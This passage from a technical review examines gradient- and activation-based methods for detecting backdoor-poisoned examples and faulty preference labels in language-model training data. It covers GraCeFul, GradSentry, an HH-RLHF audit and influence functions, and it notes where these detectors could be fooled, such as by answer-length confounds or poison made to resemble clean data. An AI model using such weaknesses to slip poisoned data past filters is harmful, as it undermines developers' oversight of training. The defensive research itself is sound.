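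Representations can also fail to separate poisoned images from clean ones. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that a backdoored classifier often gives poisoned and clean images of the target class similar activations. They instead use the direction of the gradient with respect to those activations. Their method first identifies the target class as an outlier among the classes, then filters its images by comparing their gradient directions with those of a few images known to be clean. Tran and colleagues' method does not require such trusted examples.

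### When does poison become visible in the spread?

Whether the vectors are gradients or representations, the same formula gives the extra variance. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and has a mean that differs from the clean mean by a vector of length Δ. If both groups have the same variance around their own means, mixing them adds

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

to the variance along the line between the two means.

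Suppose the clean examples have variance 1 in every direction and 5% of all examples are poisoned. If the poisoned examples are shifted by 6 standard deviations, they add 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance in the direction of the shift, raising it from 1 to 2.71. A shift of 1 standard deviation adds only about 0.05. Even knowing the direction of this smaller shift would help a defender little, because with normally distributed data, a random poisoned example would lie further in that direction than a random clean one only 76% of the time.

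Defenders don't know the direction in advance and have to estimate it from a limited number of examples. Suppose there are 100 examples in 400 dimensions, with a variance of about 1 in each dimension. The total variance is about 400, but 100 points span at most 100 dimensions, so the average variance along the sample's main directions is about 4, even with no poison in the data. The real spike has a variance of 2.71, which is below this average.

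Random matrix theory describes the effect precisely when the number of dimensions d and the number of examples n are both large. Without any poison, the largest variance in the sample is about

(1 + √(d/n))²

which is 9 in this case. If poison adds a large enough amount s along one direction, the largest variance becomes about

1 + d/n + s + d/(ns)

As s shrinks, this value falls until it reaches the poison-free level at s = √(d/n). Below that threshold, the largest variance is the same with or without the poison, and the top singular vector contains almost no information about the poison's direction. With 100 examples in 400 dimensions, the threshold is √4 = 2, so the spike of 1.71 is too small to detect this way.

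| Examples in 400 dimensions | Threshold √(d/n) | Cosine between top direction and true shift, for a spike of 1.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | near 0 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

The spike of 1.71 needs at least 137 examples to pass the threshold. The shift of 1 standard deviation, with its spike of 0.05, needs about 177,000.

Tran and colleagues' proof for their method sets a much stricter condition. When the variance is at most 1, Δ² must be at least 6/ε, which for 5% poison means a shift of about 11 standard deviations. The proof covers every distribution with that variance, including ones with many extreme values, so a smaller shift can be enough in practice.

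Real data also vary more in some directions than in others, which can make poison harder to detect. In one of Tran and colleagues' experiments, the images labelled "bird" had a top singular value of 1,194 before the attack. Poisoned images of planes raised it to 1,613, and the second-largest from 1,116 to 1,207. The poison was detectable because its effect exceeded the natural variation among birds, and a more varied class might have hidden it. The researchers tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class of pets, and the method still removed every poisoned image of a car from it.

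This kind of analysis is much harder for language models. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million of the model's 7 billion parameters. With 5,000 training examples and equal variance in all directions, the threshold would be about 160. Actual gradients vary mostly along far fewer directions, which lowers the threshold considerably, but researchers still have strong reasons to compress the gradients before comparing them.

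### Clustering the gradients of a language model

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, introduced GraCeFul, which looks for poisoned examples before fine-tuning begins. For each example, it computes the gradient for the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden vector into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. This gradient is also a matrix, with one row per token and one column per hidden dimension. GraCeFul then takes four steps:

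1. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves that vary slowly or quickly across its rows and columns.
2. Keep the slowest eighth in each direction, or 1/64 of the numbers.
3. Reduce these to 32 numbers per example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.
4. Divide the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discard the smaller cluster.

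Wu and colleagues chose the transform because earlier work had suggested that networks learn backdoors faster at low frequencies. But a standard cosine transform is a rotation, which preserves the gradients' lengths and the angles between them, so only discarding the high frequencies affects the comparison. Frequency also has an odd meaning here, because neighbouring rows belong to tokens with neighbouring index numbers, which may be unrelated. Wu and colleagues tried other layers and clustering algorithms, but did not replace the transform with an arbitrary compression of the same size, so it is unclear whether frequency matters.

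They tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets with three kinds of trigger and 10% of the training examples poisoned. Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's output for 82–99% of triggered questions without a defence and for none with GraCeFul. The filter found 98–100% of the poisoned examples in three datasets and 87–89% in the fourth, WebQA. This left around 40 poisoned examples in the WebQA training set, too few to install the backdoor.

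Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the output layer, but with gradients from the first attention layer, the attacks still succeeded 60–99% of the time.

The rule of discarding the smaller cluster removes examples even from clean datasets, because they have a smaller cluster too. When Zhao and colleagues ran GraCeFul on clean versions of the four datasets, it discarded 4–48% of the examples. If most examples are poisoned, the rule removes the clean ones instead.

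GraCeFul also did worse on a different task. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Chinese–English translation, where answers are whole sentences. GraCeFul found 84–100% of the poisoned examples in four of six tests, but only 49% and 34% in the other two, where the attacks still succeeded 79% and 87% of the time. Those two tests had less poison, at 1% and 2%, and the answers were longer than in the question-answering datasets. Either difference could explain the result.

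### Scoring each example by its singular values

Zhao and colleagues designed GradSentry to avoid clustering altogether. It also uses the output-layer gradient before fine-tuning, but gives each example a score of its own:

1. Keep the first eighth of the gradient matrix's rows and columns.
2. Compute the 16 largest singular values, which measure the matrix's size along its main independent directions.
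3. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, and divide it by log 16.

The score is 0 if a single direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. GradSentry removes the examples that score above a cutoff, which it sets at the lowest point between two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

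Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on the same four datasets with four attacks, again using Llama-2-7B with 10% of the examples poisoned. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50–99.5% of the time. With GradSentry, attack success was 0% and recall was 100% in all 16 settings. Fine-tuning all the parameters gave the same two figures. Recall also stayed at 100% when they varied the share of poisoned examples from 1% to 90%.

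Precision varied more. F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 97–99.9% on three datasets but only 70–73% on WebQA. Since recall was 100%, this implies a precision of 54–58% on WebQA, so the filter removed between 240 and 300 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. When no examples were poisoned, it removed 11% of WebQA, compared with less than 1% of the other three datasets.

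Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example scores high because it must both preserve normal behaviour and link the trigger to the malicious output, which spreads its gradient over more directions. In their view, a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does.

### Does the score measure answer length?

A simpler explanation follows from the form of the gradient. For the output layer, Zhao and colleagues write it as

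Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

where pₜ is the vector of predicted probabilities at position t, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the hidden vector at that position. Each term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has only one nonzero singular value. A sum of T such terms has at most T. Keeping only some of the rows and columns cannot increase that number.

If training counts only the loss on the answer, T is the number of answer tokens. The entropy is then at most log T, so the score is at most log T / log 16 for answers of up to 16 tokens.

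| Answer tokens | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.90 |
| 16 or more | 1.00 |

According to Wu and colleagues, answers in the four datasets average 4.8 to 5.6 tokens. Each attack appends the same invitation, roughly a dozen tokens long, to click a link. A typical clean answer therefore cannot score much above 0.6, while every poisoned answer is long enough to score 0.9 or more. Zhao and colleagues' best cutoffs for Llama-2-7B lie between 0.749 and 0.822. A clean answer of seven tokens or fewer cannot reach any of them, whatever its content.

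The length of the answer only sets an upper limit on the score. A long answer can still get a low score if the model predicts most of its tokens well, because the factor pₜ − eₜ is then small for all but a few terms. The score therefore depends roughly on how many tokens the model predicts poorly. Almost any model would give a low probability to an invitation to click a link after the name of a city, whether or not the question contained a trigger.

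Zhao and colleagues do not report a test that holds answer length constant, nor do they compare their score with the number of answer tokens or the total loss. They also don't state whether the loss includes the prompt. If it did, even clean examples would have many more than 16 terms and the limit would not matter. Prompts in the CoQA dataset average 467 tokens, so a dozen extra tokens would then hardly change the gradient. But GradSentry separated the two groups almost perfectly on CoQA, which suggests that the loss included only the answer.

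Their comparison of layers gives another clue. In the model's last block, some weight matrices affect only the prediction at the current position, so their gradients have one term per answer token, like the output layer's. Later positions use the attention keys and values of earlier ones, so the gradients of the key and value matrices also include terms from the prompt. If the number of answer tokens is what separates clean from poisoned examples, the separation should be weaker for these matrices. The table shows the best F1 any cutoff could achieve with each gradient.

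| Gradient from | Positions that contribute | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | answer | 99.9% |
| Last block, feed-forward matrices | answer | 99.6–99.9% |
| Last block, attention queries and outputs | answer | 98.9–99.1% |
| Last block, attention values | prompt and answer | 93.2% |
| Last block, attention keys | prompt and answer | 83.7% |

The results follow the predicted order, but they come from one model and apparently a single attack, and keys and values might be less informative for some other reason. In a middle block, where the prompt contributes to every matrix, the best F1 ranged from 34% to 95%, so the number of answer tokens is probably not the only source of the signal. Zhao and colleagues take the same results as evidence that the layers closest to the output respond most directly to manipulated answers.

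Long answers could also explain WebQA's false alarms. Its training prompt is an instruction to list all relevant answers, and a long list gives the gradient many terms. But FreebaseQA uses the same prompt and has almost no false alarms. The average answer lengths are similar, at 5.2 and 4.8 tokens, so length could explain the difference only if WebQA has more answers that are much longer than average.

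Other research shows that a high score is not specific to poisoned examples. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) computed nearly the same quantity for the attention layers of several language models. They used all the singular values and took the exponential of the entropy, which gives an effective number of directions. For one set of instructions, this number was 89–165 for the examples ranked highest by a standard quality measure and 13–14 for those ranked lowest. Difficult mathematics problems with long worked solutions had the highest values of all. A filter that removed every high-scoring example would therefore risk discarding some of the most useful training data.

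### What a fair test would need

We can't yet conclude from the 100% recall that GradSentry detects backdoors. Every poisoned answer contains the whole appended string, so a rule that removes all answers at least as long as that string would also have 100% recall. Its precision would depend on how many clean answers are that long, and there may be few, since clean answers average about five tokens.

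One way to separate the two explanations is to append a harmless string of the same length to some clean answers, with no trigger in the question. If these examples score as high as the poisoned ones, the score measures the appended text. Another way is to use a backdoor that replaces one short answer with another of the same length. GradSentry should miss many of these examples if the length explanation is right, but should still find them if Zhao and colleagues' explanation is right.

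The same doubt applies to GraCeFul. Each answer token puts a large entry in its own row of the gradient matrix, unless the model already expected that token. The poisoned examples' answers contain the same words, so they all have large entries in the same dozen rows, which may be enough to form a cluster. The model has not yet been fine-tuned when these gradients are computed, so it has not learned any link between the trigger and the output, and the cluster may come only from the shared words.

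A defender can find repeated words without computing gradients. Chen and colleagues compare each answer with the output of a small reference model and set aside the answers that differ most. They then cluster these answers by their word counts, giving more weight to rare words. The poisoned answers form tight groups because they share the attacker's text, which the more varied clean answers lack. In the six translation tests where they also ran GraCeFul, this method found 97.6–99.8% of the poisoned examples with almost no false alarms. It requires a reference model that the same attacker has not poisoned.

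Text clustering and answer length would not help much against a backdoor that only changes which of several ordinary answers the model gives. The science-question backdoor discussed earlier was of this kind, and influence scores reliably found its examples only when the target was chosen using knowledge of the trigger. Attackers can also design poison to resemble clean data in gradient space, and Zhao and colleagues claim robustness only against the attacks they tested.

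## Can gradients find inconsistent preference labels?

Preference labels that contradict the labels on similar prompts tend to produce gradients that oppose the rest of training, but so do many sound labels. Figures from an audit of 160,800 comparisons suggest that if an auditor flagged every comparison whose gradient opposed the rest of training, only about one flag in five would be correct. Researchers have had more success when they start from examples of the behaviour they want, but they have to decide in advance whose preferences count as correct.

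### Two parts of the variance

With the winning response written first, the DPO gradient on a preference pair is

g = −β w d

where w is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, and d is the gradient of the winner's log-probability minus the gradient of the loser's. In their work on the order in which DPO should see its training data, Li and colleagues split the variance of this gradient into a direction part and a weight part. Leaving out the constant β, it is

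variance ≈ E[w]² · Tr Var(d) + E[‖d‖²] · Var(w)

where E stands for an average over examples and Tr for the trace. The formula is exact if the weight is independent of the direction.

The nine-to-one vote shows when that holds. An untrained model predicts 0.5, so every vote has a weight of 0.5. The direction is 1 for the nine majority votes and −1 for the dissenting one, so its variance is 0.36. The direction part is 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, and the weight part is zero. Once the model predicts 0.9, the majority votes have a weight of 0.1 and the dissenting vote has a weight of 0.9. The formula now gives 0.012 + 0.058 = 0.07, although the true variance is still 0.09. It falls short because the only vote with the opposite direction also has the largest weight.

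Li and colleagues attribute the direction part mainly to complex prompts and the weight part mainly to pairs of similar quality. The second link is doubtful because a model that can hardly tell two responses apart gives a weight near 0.5 whichever one is labeled better, so the weight can vary little. Li and colleagues trained a model on UltraFeedback, a dataset with quality scores from GPT-4, and measured the variance of the gradient norm. It was 2.7 to 3.2 times as high for the most complex third of prompts as for the simplest third. It also rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 from pairs with a clear winner to ambiguous pairs, by their ranking convention. However, two opposite gradients of equal length have the same norm, so this measurement cannot detect conflict.

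High variance can also be a sign of useful data. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to a prompt, use a reward model to predict how often each response would be preferred to each of the others, and take the variance of those predictions. If all the responses are about equally good, every prediction is near 0.5 and the variance is near zero. They prove that the size of a prompt's average DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them. This variance comes from differences between responses, so an auditor who treated it as a sign of bad labels would delete some of the best prompts.

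### What happens to minority votes

The reward margin of a vote is the DPO score s, counted in favour of the response the annotator chose. On a single pair, a vote for A has margin s and a vote for B has margin −s, so training can't raise one without lowering the other. With nine votes for A and one for B, the best fit is s = log 9, or about 2.2. The dissenting vote then has a margin of −2.2, even though nothing has gone wrong.

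Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, observed this pattern in two small language models. They turned survey questions about global issues into dialogues and chose the preferred answers in proportion to how common each opinion was in a given country. During DPO training, the margins rose for the most common opinions but stayed negative and kept falling for the least common ones. Yao and colleagues regard the minority opinions as legitimate. In their alternative to DPO, the model first states a belief and then writes a response that fits it, so opposite preferences no longer apply to the same input.

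A label that the model's predictions increasingly contradict may be a mistake or a minority view. The same ambiguity affects attempts to audit real preference data.

### An audit of HH-RLHF

The preference dataset that Song and colleagues searched for contradictions is HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic. In it, people compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The search had five steps:

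1. For each comparison, find the 15 others with the most similar prompts.
2. Ask Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, which reply the annotator preferred, and record the log-probability of the actual label.
3. Ask again with one neighbour and its label in the prompt as an example. Do this for each neighbour and average the change in log-probability.
4. Standardise this average against those of the neighbours, and flag the 8,500 comparisons furthest from the median in either direction.
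5. Show each flagged comparison to another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beside the neighbour that lowered its label's probability most. Ask whether either label is objectively wrong.

Labels at both extremes matter. A label at the negative end looks ordinary by itself and becomes implausible only after the model is trained on annotators' labels for similar conversations. The model initially gave labels at the positive end such low probability that training on almost any example raised it.

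Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the cases, which yielded 3,873 faulty comparisons. It identified the flagged comparison itself as faulty in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% when Song and colleagues picked comparisons at random. In an example from the test data, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The annotator preferred a reply that suggests trying to drive first as a test over one that suggests taking a bus or taxi.

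### Does training oppose the contradictions?

Song and colleagues used gradients only after these flags had been produced, to check whether the contradictions conflict with the rest of the data. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the whole dataset with DPO and LoRA. After 100 of the 1,254 training steps, they computed the gradient of the loss on each comparison they were studying, over all 86.6 million LoRA parameters. They took its inner product with the change in the parameters between steps 100 and 600. If the product is positive, the change should raise the loss on that comparison.

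| Group | Loss at step 100 | Opposed by steps 100–600 | Loss at step 600 | Opposed by steps 600–1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | 0.681 | 37.0% | 0.577 | 33.7% |
| Flagged, then cleared by Gemini | 0.700 | 44.9% | 0.648 | 37.7% |
| Confirmed contradictions | 0.704 | 56.7% | 0.925 | 50.1% |

At step 100 all the losses were close to 0.693, the loss of a model that predicts 0.5 for everything. The weight w was then about 0.5 for nearly every label, so it was little help in identifying the wrong ones. Gradient directions already differed between the groups, but the losses of the confirmed and cleared comparisons diverged only between steps 100 and 200.

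The cleared comparisons are the most informative control because they had equally extreme scores in step 4 and almost the same loss and gradient norm as the confirmed ones. Clean and confirmed comparisons differ by 19.7 percentage points. Cleared comparisons show 7.9 points of that gap too, so this part may reflect what the flagging score selects. The other 11.8 points are associated with Gemini's verdict. Small differences in loss also explain part of the gap, which narrowed to 14.1 points (42.6% for clean and 56.7% for confirmed) when Song and colleagues matched the two groups by loss.

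By step 1,200, the model ranked the recorded winner higher in only 41% of the confirmed contradictions, compared with 71% of the clean sample. It had learned the opposite of many recorded labels, as Yao and colleagues' models did with minority opinions.

The contradictions' gradients also became more similar to each other. At step 600, the average inner product between two of them, relative to the squared norm, was 76 times as large as in the clean sample, though still only 0.012. The annotators' errors may follow a pattern, or the similarity may be a result of training, since a model that has learned a preference will produce similar gradients for all the labels that contradict it. The timing fits training better, because at step 100 the confirmed contradictions' gradients were slightly less aligned with each other than those of the cleared comparisons.

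### From a difference in rates to a flag

The difference between 56.7% and 37.0% is far too large to be chance, but it would make a poor filter. Take 1,000 comparisons and suppose that 15% are faulty, about the rate that Gemini found in the random sample. Training opposes 56.7% of the 150 faulty comparisons, or 85, and 37.0% of the 850 sound ones, or 315. The precision of flagging every opposed comparison is therefore

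85 / (85 + 315) ≈ 21%

The auditor would flag 40% of the dataset and still miss 65 of the 150 faulty comparisons. About 20% of the flags would be correct, compared with 15% if the auditor picked comparisons at random.

The precision estimate depends on which comparisons are used to represent the sound ones. If the cleared group is representative, the precision falls to 18%. But Gemini also marked 12% of the never-flagged comparisons as faulty, so the clean sample probably contains errors too. Correcting for these would raise the precision to about 23%.

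An auditor could do better by using the size of the inner product as well as its sign. Scored as yes or no, opposition separates the confirmed and clean groups with an AUC of about 0.60. Song and colleagues report an AUC of 0.657 for their in-context score and 0.706 for the DPO loss at step 600. These three figures may not cover the same mix of comparisons. Still, the loss is a strong alternative because it requires no per-example gradients, although it is available only after hundreds of training steps, while the in-context score is available before training.

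### What cleaning the data gained

Song and colleagues then retrained the model from scratch on several versions of the dataset. The original data gave 68.45% accuracy on the full test set. Reversing the labels that Gemini marked as wrong, and deleting comparisons where it accepted neither reply, raised this to 68.96%, or about 44 more correct answers out of 8,535. Deleting nearly all the flagged comparisons without using Gemini gave 68.79%. They did not test deleting the same number of comparisons at random, so part of these small differences may be noise.

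The gains look larger on 142 test comparisons whose labels Gemini had reversed. Deleting the flagged training data raised accuracy there from 69.0% to 72.5%, but that is a difference of five comparisons. The researchers got better evidence by starting from a shared checkpoint at step 1,000 and finishing training five times on the repaired data and five times on the original data. Every repaired run did better on the 142 comparisons, with an average accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 68.3% for the original data. On the whole test set with corrected labels, the average gain was only 0.15 points.

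All of this relies on Gemini's verdicts, which no human annotators checked. For the test set, Song and colleagues also collected verdicts from Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. The three models found contradictions in 38%, 35% and 25% of 448 cases, and any two of them agreed on 60–68% of the cases. Independent verdicts at those rates would agree on 54–57%. They attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in strictness, but this can't be the main reason. If the models differed only in strictness, then in any pair, the model that found more contradictions would have found all of the other's, and the two would have agreed on 87–97% of the cases.

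Trained models also agree with the arbitrators. Three of them rejected the human label on 73–83% of the label errors in the test set that Gemini confirmed, compared with about 37% of the whole test set. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this may be only because language models share the same preferences.

Using several judges seems to help. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, none of which uses gradients. The best method removed a comparison when a majority of six reward models disagreed with its label. It produced the model with the highest average reward on all four datasets, well ahead of a single GPT-4o judge on three. Here too, a reward model gave the final score, so the result shows agreement among models more than agreement with people.

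### Filtering by gradient during training

In Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, gradients do produce the flags. At each training step, the method computes the gradient of every preference pair in a small batch and drops the pairs whose gradient has a negative inner product with the batch average. The batch average includes the pair's own gradient, so with b pairs in the batch, the score of pair j is

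‖gⱼ‖²/b + (1/b) Σ gᵢ · gⱼ, summed over the other pairs i

The first term is never negative, so a pair with a very long gradient can pass the test even if that gradient points against all the others. Jia and colleagues found that this term dominated the score, so they also tested a version without it.

The experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback after 0%, 20% or 40% of the pairs had been corrupted by swapping labels and mismatching responses. The table shows how often the final model preferred the right response on clean test data.

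| Filter | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| 10% removed by the model's reward margin | 56.5% | 54.4% | 48.6% |
| Opposed pairs, own gradient included | 56.2% | 52.4% | 44.1% |
| Opposed pairs, own gradient left out | 56.8% | 55.4% | 52.0% |

Leaving out the pair's own gradient made a large difference on corrupted data. But the gain in final accuracy over the much simpler reward-margin filter was statistically significant only with 40% corruption. All the accuracies were close to 50%, so even with the best filter, the model learned little about the preferences.

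These gains are compatible with the low precision on HH-RLHF. A filter can help even if most of the pairs it flags are sound, because dropping a sound pair loses only a little data, while keeping a corrupted one trains the model toward the wrong response. Artificially corrupted pairs may also be easier to detect than real annotators' mistakes.

The method assumes that most gradients in a batch point in a good direction, so it can suppress minority views. Suppose each batch contains two votes on the nine-to-one comparison, and the other gradients are at right angles to theirs. The filter keeps both votes if they agree and drops both if they differ, because their gradients then oppose each other. Batches with two votes for A are 81 times as common as batches with two for B, so the model learns to predict A with probability 81/82, or 0.988, instead of 0.9. The distortion shrinks if each batch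 contains more votes on the same comparison.

### Comparing labels with a trusted set

An influence function can judge labels against trusted examples that the auditor chooses, instead of against the majority. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, after changing 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer reply. To find these labels, they estimated each comparison's influence on the loss over 2,629 trusted comparisons in which the better reply was also short. The AUC was 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for scores based on the model's confidence or on distance from the trusted examples. For labels changed to favour flattering replies, the AUC was 0.71.

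The results depended heavily on the trusted set. When Min and colleagues took it from a different dataset, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.62. As few as 50 examples were enough if they came from the right distribution.

The method also found labelling errors that were already in the original data. Human reviewers examined the 100 original comparisons that most increased the loss on the trusted set, and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 mislabelled, which is close to the 14.9% that Gemini found in a separate random sample of HH-RLHF.

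Whether a label counts as harmful depends on whose labels are the standard. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, and a less skilled labeller, Bob, who weighted qualities such as correctness and brevity differently. They adjusted Bob's weights according to how his labels influenced the loss on Alice's labels, and the share of labels on which the two agreed rose by 15.8%. If they had called Bob the expert, the same calculation would have moved Alice's weights towards Bob's.

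Removing harmful labels has helped less than one might expect from being able to find them. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries. They removed the 10% of examples with the most harmful influence on 100 validation comparisons and retrained. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test comparisons, sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points. To save compute, they also left out the original texts, so the model judged each summary without seeing what it summarised.

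The same experiment tested the plain inner product of gradients, without the curvature correction. It was about as good as random selection at finding harmful examples, but better than the influence function at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of examples that it ranked most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the influence function's top 30% left accuracy at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the loss curves more sharply around harmful examples, but they did not test this.

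### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

In some of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors themselves, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) starts from a fault that arose by accident. OLMo 2 7B is an open language model whose developers also released the version from just before DPO training. That earlier version refuses requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. After DPO, the model still refuses unless the user adds a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. With that limit, it complied in 95% of attempts.

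To find the training data responsible, the researchers used the earlier model's activations instead of gradients. For each of 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions, they subtracted the model's average activations on the old refusal from those on the new, harmful response. They averaged these differences to get the probe. For each of the 378,000 training comparisons, they then computed the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected responses, and ranked the comparisons by its cosine similarity to the probe.

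The researchers compared this ranking with one from GPT-5-mini, which scored how toxic each response was, and one from LESS, a gradient-based influence method given the same 150 requests as its target. Removing the probe's top 30,000 comparisons and repeating DPO cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than either alternative did. Once built, the probe took about 12 GPU-hours for the whole dataset, compared with 128 for LESS. LESS and GPT-5-mini did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest comparisons, so the gradients may have been just as good at finding the most important examples. The study tested only one gradient method, on one behaviour.

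Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the probe's top 30,000 comparisons cut the behaviour by 78%, more than removing those comparisons did, but slightly reduced mathematical ability. Removing all data from four of the 20 language models that wrote the responses cut the behaviour by 84%.

In contrast, Yeh and Li found that removing suspect comparisons generally works better than reversing them. The precision of the flags may explain the difference. A wrong removal loses one comparison, but a wrong reversal creates a new error, so reversing labels adds more errors than it fixes unless most flags are right. At the 21% precision calculated for HH-RLHF, reversing the flagged labels would create almost four errors for each one it corrected.

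### Mistakes or different values?

Some of the contradictions in HH-RLHF are mistakes by almost any standard. Song and colleagues list cases in which the annotator preferred a reply that breaks off mid-sentence or cites invented web addresses. Two of their other categories are harder to classify. In one, annotators preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, and in the other, they preferred an evasive reply to a helpful answer. Many requests fall between these, and thoughtful people disagree about which ones a model should answer. Gemini's instructions were to leave close calls alone, but they also gave harmlessness over helpfulness as an example of a guideline, so an annotator who consistently put helpfulness first could still count as wrong.

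A single judge can also be inconsistent. In the OLMo 2 data, Goodfire found one cluster of comparisons in which the accepted response complied with a harmful request and another in which it refused. One accepted response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and another was a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. GPT-4o graded all the responses using a rubric, so differences between human annotators can't explain this conflict.

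Values may also compete without producing opposing gradients. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes models trained with DPO on one set of preferences and then on another. On HH-RLHF, the gradients of the two objectives were almost at right angles, yet the margins on the first set still fell during the second stage.

When human labels contradict each other, neither a gradient nor a model's verdict can show whether an annotator made a mistake or meant the answer, because anonymous forced choices don't contain that information. Finding out requires asking the same annotators again, which an audit makes practical by narrowing 160,800 comparisons to 3,873. If the annotators stand by their answers, the developers have to decide which preferences the model should follow.

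## Can gradients separate groups of examples that teach different behaviours?

Gradients can often separate training examples by task, author, or how badly the model handles them. It is harder to show that they can find an unknown group that teaches a harmful behaviour. Clustering always returns groups, even from data that contain none, and a group of examples can affect a model quite differently from the sum of its members' estimated effects.

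### Peaks and variance

Suppose half of a dataset's gradients lie close to −1 along some direction and half lie close to 1. Their mean is zero and their variance is 1. A bell curve can have the same mean and variance but has no natural place to split. In the two-peaked case, training a separate model on each half would remove nearly all the spread. An analyst can distinguish these cases by the shape of the distribution, but not by its variance.

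According to the law of total variance, total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' means. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) relies on this law. It clusters examples by their LoRA gradients and trains a separate set of LoRA matrices on each cluster. The paper states that no cluster has a higher variance than the whole dataset, but the law guarantees this only for the average across clusters. If 98 gradients are 0 and two others are 10 and 14, the best split into two clusters puts 10 and 14 together. That cluster has a variance of 4, while all 100 gradients have a variance of 2.9.

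A drop in variance after clustering is also weak evidence that groups exist. Cutting a bell curve in half at its mean removes 64% of its variance, even though the curve contains only one group. Better evidence comes from checking whether clustering recovers known groups, or from changing the training data and observing the effect.

### GRASP: finding groups that a classifier handles badly

*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called GRASP. In Waterbirds, one of the paper's datasets, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. A classifier learns to rely on the background and then fails on the few birds in unusual settings. The typical and unusual examples push the model's use of the background in opposite directions, though this is not conflicting supervision in the strict sense, because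 all the labels may be right.

In a logistic regression, the gradient of the score is the vector of features x with an extra 1 for the constant term, so the loss gradient is

g = (p − y)(x, 1)

Well-classified examples have gradients near zero whatever their features, so a majority group that forms several clumps in feature space collapses into one clump in gradient space. The gradients of misclassified examples keep almost their full length and stay apart from each other if the examples' features differ. A mislabelled example also has a long gradient, but it is usually isolated.

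GRASP has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and compute every example's gradient.
2. Within each class, subtract the mean gradient and compute the cosine similarity between every two examples.
3. Run DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins examples with enough close neighbours into clusters and sets isolated examples aside as outliers.
4. Discard the outliers and train a new model to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

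An example shows why subtracting the mean works better for gradients than for features. Suppose a class has 95 majority examples, to which the model gives the right label with probability 0.95, and 5 minority examples, for which that probability is 0.05. Let the groups' average features be (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and let the second feature vary by about 1 without affecting the prediction. The class mean is 0.2 away from the majority's mean, so majority examples lie on both sides of it. Subtracting the class mean from the features gives the majority examples (2, 1) and (2, −1) a cosine similarity of −0.92, as if they belonged to opposite groups.

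In the gradients, the small prediction error shrinks the majority's variation from 1 to 0.05. The minority's long gradients pull the class mean about 0.11 away from the majority's mean. The same two examples now have a cosine similarity of 0.66, so clustering can put them together.

Zeng and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched the true groups. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

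| Dataset | Same clustering on features | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.042 | 0.745 |
| COMPAS, records used to predict reoffending | 0.296 | 0.545 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 0.209 | 0.264 |

The huge gap on Waterbirds depends partly on the choice of DBSCAN. With k-means, a simpler clustering algorithm, features reached 0.393 and gradients 0.724.

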